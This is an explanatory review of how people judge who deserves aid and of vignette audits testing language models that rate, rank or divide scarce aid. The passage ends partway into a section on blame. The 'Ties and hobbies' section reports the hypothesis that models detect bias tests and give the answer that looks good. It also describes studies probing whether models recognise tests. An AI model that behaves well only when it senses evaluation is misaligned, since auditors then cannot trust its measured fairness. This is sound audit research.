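# Deservingness judgments by language models asked to allocate scarce aid

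## What deservingness means and how people judge it

Deservingness is an observer's judgment of how much a person ought to be helped. Researchers who study public support for the welfare state usually measure it by describing someone who asks for aid, changing a detail, and checking whether respondents then want to give less. Their results are a natural baseline for testing whether language models respond to the same details, now that charities, benefit offices and hospitals can ask models to sort claimants.

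Suppose a charity asks a language model how to divide the last $1,100 in its rent fund between two tenants. Each owes $1,100, faces eviction on the same day, and has two children and no savings. One lost a warehouse job when the company cut staff, and the other lost a job at the same warehouse by repeatedly turning up drunk. Nothing else about them differs.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its developers have usually trained it further to follow instructions. When a user gives it the two appeals and asks for a score out of ten, an order of priority or a split in dollars, the text it writes next is the rating, ranking or division.

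The two tenants are in the same trouble, but many readers will still be inclined to favour the one who lost the job in the staff cuts. The detail that prompts this inclination, here the reason for the job loss, is a deservingness cue. The inclination is a fact about the reader and settles nothing about desert, which is the moral claim that a person really does merit something because of what they did or are. After equally careful thought, one reader who feels the inclination might conclude that heavy drinking is an illness and that the tenants merit the same, while another might decide that the drinker has forfeited part of the claim. They disagree about desert, and counting how many people share the inclination can't establish who is right.

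Eligibility depends on a rule. If the charity's written criteria cover any tenant in the county who is a month behind on rent and earns below a set amount, both tenants qualify, and a caseworker who sends the whole sum to one of them because of the drinking has added a condition to the rule. Many unemployment insurance schemes do include such a condition. They withhold benefits from people who lose their work through misconduct, so the drinking would bear on eligibility as well as sympathy. In practice, a caseworker's view of who deserves help can differ from who is eligible. *Rule bending on the frontlines of public service delivery* (Hansen, 2022), a registered experiment with Danish social workers, set out to examine a claim from earlier research that frontline workers who meet such cues think about who deserves help and disregard legal or political standards.

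Need is how badly off the claimant is without the aid. Here, both claimants need $1,100 and have an eviction date. Need is a state of the claimant, but observers also weigh it when they judge deservingness. They might see a tenant as less needy if the tenant is to blame for the arrears, even though the amount owed is the same.

### The five criteria

The standard list of criteria people use to judge deservingness is control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need, known by the acronym CARIN. The list goes back to the sociologist Wim van Oorschot's *Who should get what, and why?* (2000). *The social legitimacy of targeted welfare* (2017), edited by van Oorschot, Roosma and colleagues, made CARIN the field's common vocabulary. The examples below adapt the criteria to the rent fund.

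| Criterion | What the observer considers | A cue that raises deservingness | A cue that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | How far the claimant is responsible for the hardship | The employer cut staff | The claimant lost the job through drinking |
| Attitude | How grateful, polite or compliant the claimant appears | The letter thanks the charity for considering it | The letter demands the money as a right |
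| Reciprocity | What the claimant has given, or can be expected to give, in return | Twenty years of work and social insurance payments | No record of work or contribution |
| Identity | How far the claimant belongs to the same group as those who pay or decide | Grew up in the donors' town | Arrived recently from abroad |
| Need | How badly off the claimant is without the aid | Eviction on Friday, no savings | Savings that would cover the rent |

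Control runs the opposite way from the others: the more of it a claimant had, the less deserving the claimant looks.

CARIN roughly predicts how people judge whole groups as well as individuals. Old people score well on nearly every criterion, since nobody chooses to age and most pensioners have paid into the welfare system. Survey respondents fairly consistently rank them as most deserving, followed by the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and immigrants last. Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2020) report this ranking in their working paper *R.I.C.E* and object that Van Oorschot assembled the five criteria from earlier findings, without a theory of why these should matter and others should not.

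### Why the cues work on people

Two theories address that gap. The older one is the psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory, in which an observer sees someone in trouble and looks for the cause. If the person could have controlled the cause, the observer gets angry and doesn't help; if not, the observer feels sympathy and helps. The theory is testable because, in it, beliefs about control affect helping through these emotions. If Weiner is right, persuading a reader that alcohol dependence is an illness should make the reader less angry at the tenant who drank and then more willing to pay, even though the facts of the dismissal have not changed.

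The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his collaborators offer the other theory, the "deservingness heuristic", a quick decision rule that needs little information. *Social Welfare and Evolved Intuitions about Helping* (Petersen, 2014) describes the rule as asking whether recipients are making an effort to get by on their own. Petersen and his collaborators argue that humans evolved to spot cheats because people in small groups gained by sharing food only with those who would return the favour later. On this account, people now apply the same ability to strangers who claim benefits from the state.

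Anger and compassion appear in both theories, and both predict the same judgments of the two tenants as described so far. They differ on why the cause of the hardship matters. In attribution theory, people use the cause to decide how much the claimant is to blame. In Petersen's account, they use it as evidence of what the claimant will do next, and other evidence can outweigh it. Suppose the tenant who drank has been sober for four months and applies for work every day. The tenant is as much to blame for losing the job as before, but no longer looks like a cheat. If readers become more sympathetic to this tenant, that favours Petersen's account, although a defender of Weiner can reply that failing to look for work is itself a controllable cause of staying poor, and that the sober tenant has removed it. The experiments below show that current effort strongly affects judgments, but they don't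 show which of the two explanations is right.

Petersen's theory also claims that the rule operates automatically. In *Deservingness versus values in public opinion on welfare*, Petersen, Slothuus and colleagues cite Weiner's observation that people judge the intentions of the needy in many settings, from lending lecture notes to helping a drunk in the subway. To see whether people respond the same way in politics, they had interviewers telephone 2,043 Danish adults in the spring of 2006 and ask whether a person on social welfare should face stricter requirements to take part in job training and similar schemes. Each respondent heard about one of four people: a young man, an old man who had worked all his life, a woman in her fifties who had been injured at work, or a woman in her fifties who had not. Respondents' political values usually predict their answers to welfare questions well, but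 the influence of those values disappeared when the description contained clear cues. The cues affected the most and least politically sophisticated respondents equally.

Cues that can displace personal values may also displace national ones. Aarøe and Petersen (2014) tested this in *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*, with nationally representative samples of about 1,000 people each in Denmark and the United States. Each respondent read one of three descriptions. One mentioned only a man on social welfare. Another described a man who had always worked, had lost his job through a work injury and was keen to find a new one. The third described a man who was lazy and unwilling to look for work. Respondents then said whether the eligibility requirements for social welfare should be stricter for people like him.

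With no information about the man, Americans were more sceptical than Danes. With either of the fuller descriptions, the two publics were statistically indistinguishable, and both were ready to help the injured worker and hard on the lazy one. The two countries therefore seem to differ mainly in what people assume about a welfare recipient when they have no other information. Aarøe explained the difference in *Have you been unlucky*, Weirsøe's (2014) report on the study for Aarhus University: "It's all about Danes tending to regard people on welfare as unlucky", whereas Americans tend to think of them as lazy. Aarøe also concluded that a politician who gets the public to accept a label can change opinion quickly. Danish debate already had the stock figures "Lazy Robert" and "Poverty-stricken Carina".

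The result is striking, but the design is crude. The sympathetic man differs from the bare description in his injury, work record and motivation all at once, so we can't tell which of them affected people's judgments. The unsympathetic description includes a verdict ("clearly lazy") where a real case file would contain facts. The agreement between Danes and Americans is also weak evidence that the rule dates from the Stone Age. Both groups live in rich democracies where most adults work and pay taxes, and they could have learned the same rule from that.

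### Pulling the criteria apart

To measure the effect of each cue, researchers have to vary the cues independently. They usually use vignettes, which are short constructed descriptions whose details they vary at random. In October and November 2019, Knotz and colleagues ran three vignette experiments on unemployment benefits. The first was a pre-test with 334 Americans from an online job platform. The two main rounds surveyed 360 Americans and 400 Germans, selected to resemble the general population in age, gender and education.

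Every vignette described a 35-year-old man who had earned an average income. Six things varied:

- why he was out of work (his company laid off workers, or he resigned voluntarily);
- how he regarded the benefit (an entitlement he had earned by paying taxes, or generous aid he was thankful for);
- how long he had paid social security contributions (one, two, four or eight years);
- how hard he was looking for work (from not at all up to five or six applications a week);
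- his country of birth;
- how many people depended on his income.

The details can be combined to describe 1,280 different men, and the team drew 160 of these. Each respondent judged eight, stating from 0 to 100 what percentage of his former salary each man should receive. Because the details varied at random, the average effect of resigning, for example, can be separated from the effect of having children.

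Resigning and not looking for work each lowered the benefit that people suggested for a man by about ten percentage points of his former salary. These were the largest effects, and they were similar in Germany and the United States. Compared with one year of contributions, eight years raised the suggested benefit in both countries, four years raised it only in the United States, and two years made no difference in either. Germans suggested lower benefits for Italians, Romanians and Moroccans than for Germans, but not for Austrians. Americans suggested lower benefits for men from Vietnam, Pakistan and Canada than for Americans, but not for Mexicans. Having a dependent partner, or a partner and one child, brought no significant increase in the two main samples, while having a partner and three children did. Gratitude had the smallest effect, which was insignificant in Germany and barely significant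 in the United States.

The team drew two different models from these data. In the 2020 working paper they dropped attitude and need and kept reciprocity, identity, control and effort (RICE). A year later, *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions* (Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues, 2021) restored need, and the model became NICER. In both versions reciprocity covers only past contributions, and effort is a separate criterion for what the claimant is doing now. This separation resolves an ambiguity in CARIN, under which a man who sends out job applications can score on attitude, because he shows he is willing to work, and on reciprocity, because he is trying to contribute. Earlier studies had counted such behavior under either criterion or both.

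RICE and NICER are two interpretations of the same experiments by the same people, so they are not rival theories with separate support, but their published scores can still be compared. Both scores measure how badly a model fits the ratings and add a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better. For a model with *k* parameters, *n* ratings and a maximised likelihood *L*, Akaike's criterion is AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, and the Bayesian criterion is BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*. With around 3,000 ratings per country, BIC adds about 8 points per parameter, while AIC adds 2.

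| Model | Germany, AIC | Germany, BIC | US, AIC | US, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARIN | 27,267.2 | 27,358.1 | 25,395.4 | 25,484.7 |
| NICER | 27,139.6 | 27,242.7 | 25,280.2 | 25,381.4 |
| RICE | 27,140.3 | 27,225.1 | 25,278.6 | 25,362.0 |

NICER and RICE score about equally on AIC. RICE does better on BIC by 17 to 20 points in each country, because including need adds three parameters and improves the fit too little to offset BIC's larger penalty for them.

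CARIN's poor fit means less than it seems to, because the version in the table has no measure of job search, one of the two strongest predictors in the data. Most of the gap must come from that omission, although Knotz and colleagues attribute CARIN's worse fit to attitude being a weak predictor. When they added attitude to NICER, the fit hardly changed in Germany (*p* = 0.295) and improved slightly in the United States (*p* = 0.020). A defender of CARIN could fairly say that looking for work always belonged in the original list, under reciprocity. The data do support the narrower claim that thankful words alone have very little effect on people's judgments. Even that claim needs a caveat, because the ungrateful man in the vignette says he earned his benefit by paying taxes, which makes him sound entitled but also reminds the reader that he contributed.

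The case for dropping need is weaker still. In the working paper, Knotz and colleagues argued that people in control of their hardship are not really in need, since someone who chooses not to work could stop being poor at any time. That may be true of the man who refuses jobs, but not of the tenant who lost a warehouse job through drinking, who can't undo the loss and still owes rent. The other reason for dropping need was its small effect in the data, but the experiment varied only the number of dependants of a man who had until recently earned an average wage, and nobody in it was hungry or about to lose a home.

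Need can matter more when people judge a particular claimant than when they judge a group. Herke and Janky (2021), in *The Role of the Deservingness Criteria*, surveyed 2,000 Hungarian internet users in November 2018. About half, chosen at random, answered general statements about single mothers, and the rest judged particular mothers in vignettes. For the general statements, attitude, identity, need and a combined measure of reciprocity and control all predicted support to about the same extent. For the vignettes, need was the strongest predictor, and respondents' views on the traditional family no longer mattered. If the deservingness heuristic is automatic, we would expect those views to stop mattering. The importance of need is harder to reconcile with the heuristic, which predicts that people given concrete details will look for effort and reciprocity rather than hardship.

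*Deservingness at the frontline* (Halling, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which blame affected support for sick people, but less than it affected support for the unemployed, apparently because people assume by default that sickness is bad luck. That assumption weakens when the illness looks self-inflicted, and respondents were more willing to help people with cancer or asthma than people with obesity or bronchitis caused by smoking. In a vignette experiment with 6,018 Germans, described in Baute's *Healthcare Deservingness*, respondents likewise held people more responsible for their health and its costs when illness followed from their own behaviour than when it followed from environmental, institutional or biological risks. However, people who make decisions about aid for a living do not always refuse those they blame.

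### What caseworkers do with blame

In February and March 2021, Halling and colleagues presented a case to caseworkers at 32 of Denmark's 94 local unemployment agencies. Mathias, 31, has missed three days of a work placement without notice. He says he gets severe headaches as a lasting effect of COVID-19, which his doctor confirms is likely. Half the caseworkers read that he was diagnosed after going shopping, and the other half read that he was diagnosed after a big New Year's celebration, held just after the prime minister had told the country on live television that such parties would be unfair to everyone else. The caseworkers then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to sanction him and how likely they were to make an extra effort for him, knowing this would leave less time for other clients. On the next page, they rated how responsible he was for catching the virus.

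| Average answer, 0 to 10 | Went shopping | Went to the party |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for catching COVID-19 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Likely to sanction him | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Likely to make an extra effort | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The caseworkers blamed the party-goer far more but treated him the same. The differences in sanctions and help were not statistically significant, and the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. (The paper's abstract gives the number of caseworkers as 1,050, but the analysis uses 1,149.) The caseworkers were also not simply following a rule that determined the answer. On sanctions, 52 per cent chose the low end of the scale and 37 per cent the high end, and caseworkers in the same office often disagreed widely.

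Blame may not have carried over because caseworkers follow professional norms of impartiality, but the design leaves other explanations open. Mathias faces a sanction for missing work, and how he caught a virus two months earlier has little to do with that. A caseworker might well have reacted to a hint that he was faking the headaches. A doctor also vouches for him in both versions. Halling and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 may have been special, because Danish authorities had so often insisted that every death from it was one too many. In an unplanned analysis, they found that the youngest and least experienced caseworkers offered the party-goer less help, while the oldest and most experienced tended to offer him more. If that held up, it would suggest that experience on the job weakens the reflex or even reverses it, but Halling and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for others to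 test.

The Danish study shows that a decision-maker can register blame, report it when asked, and still leave it out of the decision. That finding is useful for thinking about machines, but it does not mean that officials ignore deservingness in general. In other experiments, frontline workers responded to a client's motivation, competence and effort. *Deservingness and street-level decision-making* (Lundin and Häggblomb, 2022) reports survey experiments in which Swedish employment officers gave more of their working time to jobseekers in greater need.

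### Reproducing, exaggerating or rejecting the pattern

A language model would reproduce the public's pattern if, given the German and American vignettes, it took about ten points each off the man who resigned and the man who was not looking for work, rewarded a long contribution record, and hardly reacted to thanks. It would also have to mark down most of the foreign-born men, so matching the public would not show that the model is fair. Nor would it show that the model has anything like anger or evolved cheat detection, since the model could have learned the pattern from text written by people who judge this way.

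A model could exaggerate by penalizing resignation thirty points instead of ten, or by reacting strongly to a cue that people mostly disregard, such as politeness. The form of the question can also cause exaggeration. Suppose a model scores the tenant from the staff cuts at 60 on some scale and the tenant who drank at 50, the same gap the public showed over resignations. If the charity divides its $1,100 in proportion to the scores, they receive $600 and $500. If it asks for a ranking and pays in order until the money runs out, the same judgment gives the first tenant $1,100 and the second nothing. The German and American respondents could give each man any percentage without taking it from another, so their ten-point gap doesn't show how the public would split a fixed sum.

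A model that rejects the pattern would give the two tenants the same amount, which would differ from what the public did in the unemployment experiments but be close to what the Danish caseworkers did. The model may split the money evenly because it doesn't judge the tenant responsible for the drinking, or because it does but doesn't let that affect the amount. Dollar amounts alone can't show which explanation is right, so a test also needs a separate question about responsibility, like the one the Danish researchers put on the next page of their survey.

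## How vignette audits test a language model

Researchers test language models for these patterns with vignette audits, which use the same kind of vignettes that Knotz and colleagues showed to Germans and Americans.

A vignette audit combines two older methods. Sociologists have run vignette experiments, which they call factorial surveys, since the 1970s. Market researchers do much the same with products and call it conjoint analysis. Economists who study discrimination use correspondence audits, in which they send employers fictitious job applications that are identical except for the name. In the original audits, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding ones, as Young and Matthews recount in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

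### Building the cases

In the rent fund example, whose details and numbers are invented, an auditor describes each tenant using one of the two cues in the CARIN table for each of the five criteria. For example, a tenant lost the job either to staff cuts or through drinking, and has either no savings or enough to cover the rent. The auditor crosses the cues by writing a profile for every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 tenants. Everything else stays the same, including the sum owed, the eviction date and the instructions to the model.

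Rating each of the 32 tenants takes 32 prompts. Comparing them all takes 992, because there are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs and each pair is shown in both orders. That is too many for a survey respondent, but a model can answer them all. If each prompt goes into a fresh session, the tenants in one prompt can't affect the answer to the next, as they could with a person.

Only 80 of the 496 pairs differ in a single cue, 16 for each of the five cues. A transparent audit uses these pairs, and anyone who reads two letters that differ in one line can guess what is being tested. A disguised audit uses pairs that differ in more than one cue. Of the 496 pairs, 256 compare a laid-off tenant with a tenant who drank, and 240 of those also differ in at least one other cue. Within any one of the 240, the auditor can't separate the effect of the drinking from that of another cue, such as savings. Across all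 240, the auditor can, because for every pair in which the tenant who drank has the savings, there is a matching pair in which the laid-off tenant has them.

Survey researchers also like to describe two people who differ in several ways. Respondents can then always justify their choice by citing a respectable difference, so they may feel less pressure to give a socially acceptable answer.

### The average effect of one cue

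Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, defined the quantity that most of these experiments now estimate, the average marginal component effect. For the reason for the job loss, it is

effect of drinking = Σ *p*(*m*) × [*Y*(drinking, *m*) − *Y*(staff cuts, *m*)]

where *m* is one mix of the other four cues, *p*(*m*) is the share of tenants who have that mix, and *Y* is the average score or sum of money that such a tenant receives. The sum runs over all 16 mixes. In words: take two tenants who differ only in how they lost the job, find the difference in what they get, repeat this for every mix of the other cues, and average the differences. When tenants compete for money, *Y* also averages over the rivals they meet.

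If the cues vary independently of one another, subtracting the average for all the laid-off tenants from the average for all the tenants who drank gives the same number without computing the 16 differences. This works because both groups then have the same mix of savings, work records and so on. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) explain the equivalence in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*.

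The result still depends on which mix the auditor chose. Suppose the model gives tenants who drink less money, by $300 if they have savings and $100 if they don't. If half the tenants have savings, the average effect of drinking is $200. If nine in ten do, it is $280, though the model is the same. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that researchers could weight the mixes to match the real world, which for a charity would mean its actual applicants.

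### Why the order of claimants matters

Models also react to features of the prompt that carry no information about the claimant. In a hypothetical example, a model dividing the $1,100 between the two tenants might tend to give more to whichever one the prompt lists first.

| Listed first | Laid-off tenant | Tenant who drank | Laid-off tenant's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid-off tenant | $700 | $400 | $300 |
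| Tenant who drank | $500 | $600 | −$100 |
| Average of both orders | $600 | $500 | $100 |

An auditor who ran only the first order would conclude that the model heavily penalises drinking, and one who ran only the second would conclude that it favours drinkers. Averaged over both orders, the laid-off tenant gets $100 more. Each tenant is listed first once, so averaging cancels the advantage of going first. The auditor can also measure that advantage, since the first-listed tenant gets $650 on average and the second $450. But the average alone can hide the effect of order. A model that always gave the entire sum to the first tenant would average $550 each, the same as a model that split every sum equally. Auditors therefore need to report both the average and how often reversing the order changes which tenant gets more.

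One published study asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, but some kinds of people appeared more often under one option label than the other, so a model that favoured "Case 1" would seem to have a moral preference. When Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, rebuilt the scenarios with a balanced design, several of the preferences vanished for some models. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the answers. People seem less affected by presentation. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, had 408 students rate vignettes laid out as running text or as tables, and the format made no difference.

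Oh and Demberg tested models that are now old, but newer models also show order effects. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original research design and a flawed copy, and many of them often picked the original in one order but not in the other. Opus 4.6, a recent model from Anthropic, showed one of the most visible effects. The direction of the effect varies. In one of the political-science studies replicated in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the model leaned towards the second item, and in another it hardly leaned at all, yet swapping the order changed the winner in almost 9 per cent of pairs in both. Repeating the identical request changed the winner in only 1.4 per cent.

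That last number is a noise floor, the rate at which answers change when the prompt stays the same. It can be much higher. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a clinical system chose a different action in 8.7 per cent of cases when researchers re-ran the same prompt. If changing a patient's race altered 8 per cent of that system's answers, that would not be evidence of racial bias.

### FairFund-Bench

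The most direct audit of aid decisions so far is Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026), released in July by Martin Lukk of the University of Toronto. It consists of appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote five stories for each kind of need and gave every story five versions of how the trouble arose:

- no cause at all;
- an outside cause, such as a layoff;
- a mildly blameworthy choice, such as quitting;
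- a stigmatised cause, such as drinking;
- the same stigmatised cause plus an effort to put it right.

That makes 75 texts. Crossing them with four racial groups and two genders gives 600 appeals. Only the claimant's name signals race and gender. Lukk used five names for each combination, choosing ones that American raters had judged about equally competent and hardworking. This makes a gap between names less likely to reflect an impression of ability.

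In CARIN terms, the appeals vary control through the cause of the hardship and identity through the names. Every appeal ends with thanks, which holds attitude constant, and none contains much information about reciprocity. Lukk counts the three kinds of need as variation in need, but they test the effect of need only weakly, because medical, rent and education appeals differ in much more than hardship and no comparison pairs appeals of different kinds.

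Fourteen models each rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two, four or five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the same groups. Lukk prompted the models to answer only with numbers, and switched off or limited their step-by-step reasoning wherever possible. The instructions referred to "funding priority" but gave no allocation rule, so the answers depended on how each model interpreted priority.

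Lukk calls a group of appeals in one prompt a bundle. A transparent race bundle contains the same letter four times, signed for example by Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. A disguised bundle gives each of the four a different story. To keep race separate from story, Lukk rotated both through a set of four prompts:

| Prompt | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
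|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Each group gets each story once and each position once, so if a model favors story 2 or the first position, every group benefits equally.

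Four scores, all based on Cohen's *d*, summarise a model's answers. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation of results in that task, which puts ratings, ranks and dollars on one scale.

| Score | How Lukk calculates it | Better | Range across 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | Average size of the race and gender gaps, whichever way they run | Lower | 0.03 to 0.08 |
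| Deservingness alignment | Average gap between causes, positive where it runs the way CARIN predicts | Higher | 0.46 to 1.33 |
| Cross-task consistency | 1 minus the average spread of a gap across rating, ranking and dividing | Higher | 0.74 to 0.88 |
| Cross-context consistency | 1 minus the average change in the size of a gap between transparent and disguised bundles | Higher | 0.85 to 0.95 |

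By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, so demographic bias was very low in every model. A higher alignment score is meant to show only that a model's judgments are closer to what surveys have found, and Lukk warns against reading it as a measure of justice. It is also an imperfect measure of closeness, because it keeps rising as the gap between blameless and blamed claimants widens. A model that penalized drinking three times as heavily as the public does would therefore score higher than one that matched the public exactly.

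### What the names changed

When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants on the five-point scale, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. Gender made no difference. When the same models ranked appeals side by side, Black claimants ranked level with White claimants, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places behind them, and Hispanic claimants 0.044 places behind, though the interval for the Hispanic figure just includes zero.

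Lukk concludes that the format of an audit can reverse the direction of bias, which would explain why earlier audits of the same models contradicted one another. The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence for the reversal is weak. Asian claimants are the only group for whom both the advantage and the penalty are distinguishable from zero, and the advantage only barely is. A penalty of 0.067 places amounts to losing one place in every fifteen bundles.

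When dividing money in transparent bundles that varied race or gender, nearly all the models gave every claimant the same amount nearly every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split only about a third of the race bundles equally. In disguised bundles, the typical model split equally in 2 per cent of the race bundles and 28 per cent of the gender bundles. The average race gap rose from $36 in transparent bundles to $121 in disguised ones, and the average gender gap rose from $25 to $102. An equal share of $10,000 among four people is $2,500, so even the $121 gap is about 5 per cent of a share. The cause of the hardship made a much larger difference, of hundreds of dollars.

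Some models gave claimants tied ranks even though the prompt required a strict order. Ties appeared in 6.8 per cent of the transparent race bundles, compared with 0.06 per cent of the disguised ones.

Lukk takes the increase from $36 to $121 to mean that transparent audits understate bias. That seems right if the allocations change once the comparison is harder to see, but both figures are averages of absolute gaps, which can't fall below zero.

 

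Chance variation therefore raises both figures, and its effect can be larger in disguised bundles, where the sums vary with the stories. Even a model with no racial preference would show some gap there. An auditor can measure that gap by running placebo bundles, in which all the names come from one racial group and are split into groups arbitrarily. FairFund-Bench has no such bundles, so part of the $121 may be noise.

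### Does the reversal appear elsewhere?

Two months later, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal generalises. They used twelve job applications, twelve credit files and twelve emergency-room cases, with the same 40 names Lukk used. Five newer models rated the cases, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including additional checks. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in the rankings.

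They had planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female), three domains and three formats. Even if names had no effect, about two of these would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance, so they corrected for multiple tests. None of the 36 was significant after the correction. The main test, chosen in advance, was whether the Black–White gap in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

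Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller version of the ratings advantage that Lukk reported for Black applicants, but no sign of the penalty in rankings. The models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half of Lukk's 0.09. The gap was almost the same in lending, and there was none in triage. A small ratings advantage may well be real, although it shrank to almost nothing when two of the models reasoned before answering. After collecting more hiring data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places, which is below the 0.067 that Lukk reported.

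That comparison is not decisive, because Lukk's 0.067 was for Asian claimants, and Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants either. The rankings in lending and triage were also too imprecise to exclude a penalty of that size. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's appeals through their five models, both effects were in the original direction, but their intervals included zero. The reversal could be specific to charity appeals, to the way Lukk wrote them, or to forcing models to rank identical letters, or it could be due to chance.

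Audits of pain care found similar results for names and race. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on patients of four races and two sexes, and none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Answers varied far more between models than between patient groups. One configuration gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose in 6 per cent of its answers, and another did so in 93 per cent. However, the opioid estimates were imprecise, and in one of their two studies Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups.

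List position affected the rankings in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between those two effects is uncertain, so position mattered about as much as any name did, and possibly more.

### Ties and hobbies

Lukk offers three explanations for why models split money equally between Emily Johnson and Aisha Washington. The models may detect a test and give the answer that looks good. They may have seen similar bias tests in training and learned the response without inferring the test's purpose. Or they may be right to split the money equally, since a name has no bearing on need. Lukk argues that in any case the behaviour is specific to race and gender, because transparent bundles that varied the cause of hardship almost never led to equal splits.

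Comparing race with the cause of hardship is a poor way to find out why models tie applications that differ only in race. Race is both a protected attribute and irrelevant to need, while many people think the cause of someone's hardship is relevant. To tell which property produces the ties, an auditor needs a detail that is irrelevant but not protected. Some of Vohra and Ravikiran's bundles contained four applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these bundles and all the bundles that differed only in race, but none of the disguised bundles. This weakens Lukk's claim about protected attributes and fits the simpler idea that models treat equivalent applications equally.

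The hobby result doesn't rule out that the models detected the test. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had answered and asked what the request was for. In their own words, the models described 89 per cent of the transparent race bundles and 89 per cent of the hobby bundles as tests of fairness or bias. Each bundle contained four near-identical applications, which look like an experiment however they differ, so this design can't show whether a model recognised a test or saw no reason to prefer one applicant. The study also used rankings rather than dollar amounts, and its prompt said that ties were allowed, so the hobby result can't establish why models split dollars.

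How often models appear to recognise the test also depends heavily on how they are asked. When a multiple-choice question listed "a test of fairness or demographic bias" among the answers, the models picked it for 70 per cent of the disguised bundles and 74 per cent of the placebo bundles, which contained no demographic contrast. Without the list, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2 per cent of the disguised bundles. The disguise seems to work, and the multiple-choice question mostly measured how attractive that answer was.

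Both studies signal race and gender only through names, which are weak cues. A model whose judgments don't change with the name may still judge differently when a vignette includes dialect or an explicit statement of status.

The test texts also limit what these audits can show. Lukk wrote every appeal alone, in English and for an American setting, while Vohra and Ravikiran used twelve synthetic profiles per domain. Both studies used bare prompts that asked for numbers, mostly with the models' reasoning turned off, so a charity's own system could behave differently.

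### What a sound audit needs

An audit should use several formats, including the one the charity or hospital will use. A model that looks fair when it scores applicants one by one may be unfair when it ranks them, and vice versa.

A finding of no bias means little unless the audit could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. The disputed effects are roughly that small, so the method could miss them even though it would catch a large bias.

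Auditors also have to check that the cases were the same for each group. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points because the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect was −0.01.

Neither study collected human answers to the same cases, so neither can show whether a model reproduces or exaggerates human judgments. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for treasure divided among pirates rather than aid divided among claimants. It took the answers of 150 people who had each judged ten divisions, and gave models the same ten questions in the same order. The models matched the individual human answers 55 to 67 per cent of the time and applied a stricter standard of fairness than people did. People also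 disagreed with one another, so no model could have reached 100 per cent. An equivalent test for aid would have caseworkers and members of the public divide Lukk's $10,000.

Realistic text is the hardest requirement to meet. Lukk modelled the length and content of the appeals on 1.29 million real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe, but real appeals also have photographs, funding targets and a record of earlier donations. Real requests to a model are also often open-ended. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested models with requests for ordinary help, changing only details such as the user's sex. When a company co-founder wanted an email proposing a fair split of the shares, Grok 4 suggested 40 per cent if the co-founder was a man and an equal third if the co-founder was a woman. A test that accepts only a number from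 1 to 5 would never have found this difference. Staab and colleagues searched for questions that would produce such differences, so their examples show that the bias exists but not how common it is.

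## Control and blame for one's own hardship

In Lukk's audit, the cause of a claimant's hardship affected how much money the models allocated far more than any name did, and in the direction that research on the public predicts. But when another team asked models which of two patients should get a kidney, most models did not penalize a patient for a bad habit. Whether these results conflict depends partly on what the detail about the cause conveyed in each study.

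### Cause, fault, waste and reform

Take the tenant who lost a warehouse job by repeatedly turning up drunk. A reader could conclude any of four things:

- the tenant's own conduct led to the hardship;
- the tenant is at fault, having had no good excuse;
- the tenant is likely to waste the aid, for example by losing the next job and falling behind on the rent again;
- the tenant has not reformed, since the letter mentions no treatment.

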